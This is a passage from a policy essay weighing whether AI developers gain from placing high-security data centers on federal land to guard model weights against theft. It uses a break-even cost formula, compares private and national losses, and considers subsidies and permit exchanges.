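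The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, deals with high-security data centers for "Military and Intelligence Community Usage" separately from other data centers on federal land, which it covers in an item on permits. The high-security centers must be able to resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors", according to GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*. The plan doesn't guarantee commercial tenants the protection it proposes for military and intelligence agencies, even if both are on government land.

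Anthropic treated federal land as an option to offer alongside private land "when doing so aids permitting". Using federal land may save less time than companies hope. Bazilian and Owens (2026), in *The Federal AI Land Rush Is an Execution Test*, argue that controlling a site removes one bottleneck but leaves the harder work of leasing, environmental review, power and financing.

Other proposals start with network security. In a draft guideline for AI data centers, NIST recommends encryption, strict control over who can use the systems, monitoring of what goes into and out of models, and sometimes physical isolation from other networks, according to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*. None of these measures depends on the site. Physical security standards also have gaps. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds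 that current standards rarely recommend enough protection against stray signals, except for classified work, and proposes adding AI-specific requirements to an established standard.

If insiders are the main worry, securing the office matters at least as much as securing the data center. Aschenbrenner cites quantitative trading firms, where an employee could give away the firm's advantage in an hour-long conversation. These firms have largely kept their secrets without moving to government land. But they probably don't face a foreign state's full effort to steal those secrets, and Aschenbrenner doubts that any private company could withstand such an effort alone.

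### A break-even rule

A company deciding whether extra protection is worth buying can compare the expected reduction in losses with the price. A more secure site pays if:

Δp × L > C + D

- Δp is the fall in the chance of a serious loss, such as theft of the weights, over the life of the site.
- L is the size of that loss in dollars.
- C is the added cost of the site and its security.
- D is the cost of any delay.

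Suppose the added cost is $2.5 billion, a little less than the estimate for secure construction. Suppose the delay costs $5 billion, about what a gigawatt of computing loses in six months if the chips sit idle. For a loss of $100 billion, the chance has to fall by at least:

(2.5 + 5) / 100 = 7.5 percentage points

With the delay, the site is justified only if it lowers the chance by at least 7.5 percentage points, for example from 30 percent to 22.5 percent. A reduction of 2.5 points is enough if there is no delay. If the chance starts at only 5 percent, no site could reduce it by 7.5 points.

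Land alone probably couldn't reduce the risk that much. About a fifth of the routes to stealing weights on RAND's list involve getting physically close. If those routes also made up a fifth of a 30 percent risk, a perfect perimeter would remove 6 percentage points, which would justify the site only without the delay. The real reduction would probably be smaller, since some thieves would switch to another route. But physical routes could account for more than a fifth of the risk if they succeed more often than remote ones.

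A government project that included vetting, intelligence and technical help might easily pass the test. Aschenbrenner quotes a security expert who thought that China, if it made the theft its top priority, could probably steal the weights of a human-level AI even after a private crash program to secure them. The expert thought only something like a government project could reduce the chance below 10%. That implies a fall of more than 40 percentage points, which would be worth $40 billion under these assumptions. However, this is one person's estimate, and an ordinary lease includes few of the measures that would reduce the risk.

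The comparison also depends on what other protection the company could buy. Most of the $2.5 billion pays for a stronger building, which could stand on private land. If the company would build it anyway, the federal site's perimeter and nearby officers have to make up only for the delay, which would take a 5-point reduction in risk. A $60 million private buffer would pay for itself with a reduction of just 0.06 points. It makes sense to buy the cheaper protection first and then estimate how much the federal site would add.

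If a federal site opened earlier than the private alternative, D would be negative, and the site could be worthwhile even if it did nothing to prevent theft.

The size of the loss from a theft is the least certain part of this calculation. Stolen weights lose value quickly if better models appear every few months. But the SL5 draft focuses mainly on models that can automate AI research, and a rival state that stole one could use it to build the next model.

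| Size of the loss | Fall needed with $5 billion of delay | Fall needed without delay |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 75 points | 25 points |
| $20 billion | 37.5 points | 12.5 points |
| $100 billion | 7.5 points | 2.5 points |
| $1 trillion | 0.75 points | 0.25 points |

### Private loss and national loss

A company and its government can use the same rule and reach different answers, because much of the harm from stolen model weights falls on people outside the company. The company may lose sales and part of its lead, but others are harmed when a foreign military gains from the model or when criminals remove its safeguards and use it in attacks.

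Suppose the company would bear $20 billion of a $100 billion loss, and a secure site costing $7.5 billion would cut the chance of that loss by 10 percentage points. The site would save the country as a whole $10 billion in expected losses, so it would be worth building. But it would save the company only $2 billion, so the company would reasonably refuse.

Brookings similarly says that the national-security risks of AI data centers overseas are "not captured by ordinary commercial siting decisions". Those decisions also leave out the risks of domestic data centers, though these are probably smaller.

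A delay can also harm the company and the country to different degrees. If customers turn to another American company while a data center is late, the first company loses revenue but the country loses much less. A delay that let a Chinese developer take the lead could hurt the country more than the company. People who agree about the risk of theft may still disagree about the site because they disagree about the race with China.

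Competition discourages private labs from investing in security, a problem Aschenbrenner calls a tragedy of the commons. The country would be better off if every lab accepted a 10 percent slowdown for the sake of security, but a lab that did so alone might lose to its rivals. A former OpenAI researcher, speaking to Harris and Harris, guessed that the company expected only a mild punishment for bad security.

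### Who should pay

In the example, the company is $5.5 billion short of breaking even. The government could pay the difference, and everyone else would still come out ahead, because their expected losses would fall by $8 billion.

Harris and Harris favor direct funding. They would let investors pay for making AI more capable and have the government pay for security, control of the AI and oversight, which investors have less reason to support. Taxpayers could end up paying for security measures the company would have bought anyway. A fair subsidy would cover only measures beyond what the company's own potential losses justify, and officials would need good information about those losses to set it.

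IFP's exchange would compensate companies mostly by letting them start operating sooner. If each gigawatt is worth nearly $10 billion a year, getting the computers running about seven months earlier would make up the missing $5.5 billion. The government would spend little money, though neighbors might be worse off if faster permits meant weaker reviews. The exchange works only if companies must meet security requirements to get the faster permits. Trump's July 2025 order on data centers offered faster permits without that condition.

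If the law required all frontier developers to have this protection, no American company would fall behind another by complying. The companies, and eventually their customers, would pay for it. That seems fair for ordinary precautions, which protect the company's own property. It's harder to justify for defenses against a foreign state's top-priority operation, since governments normally pay for national defense.
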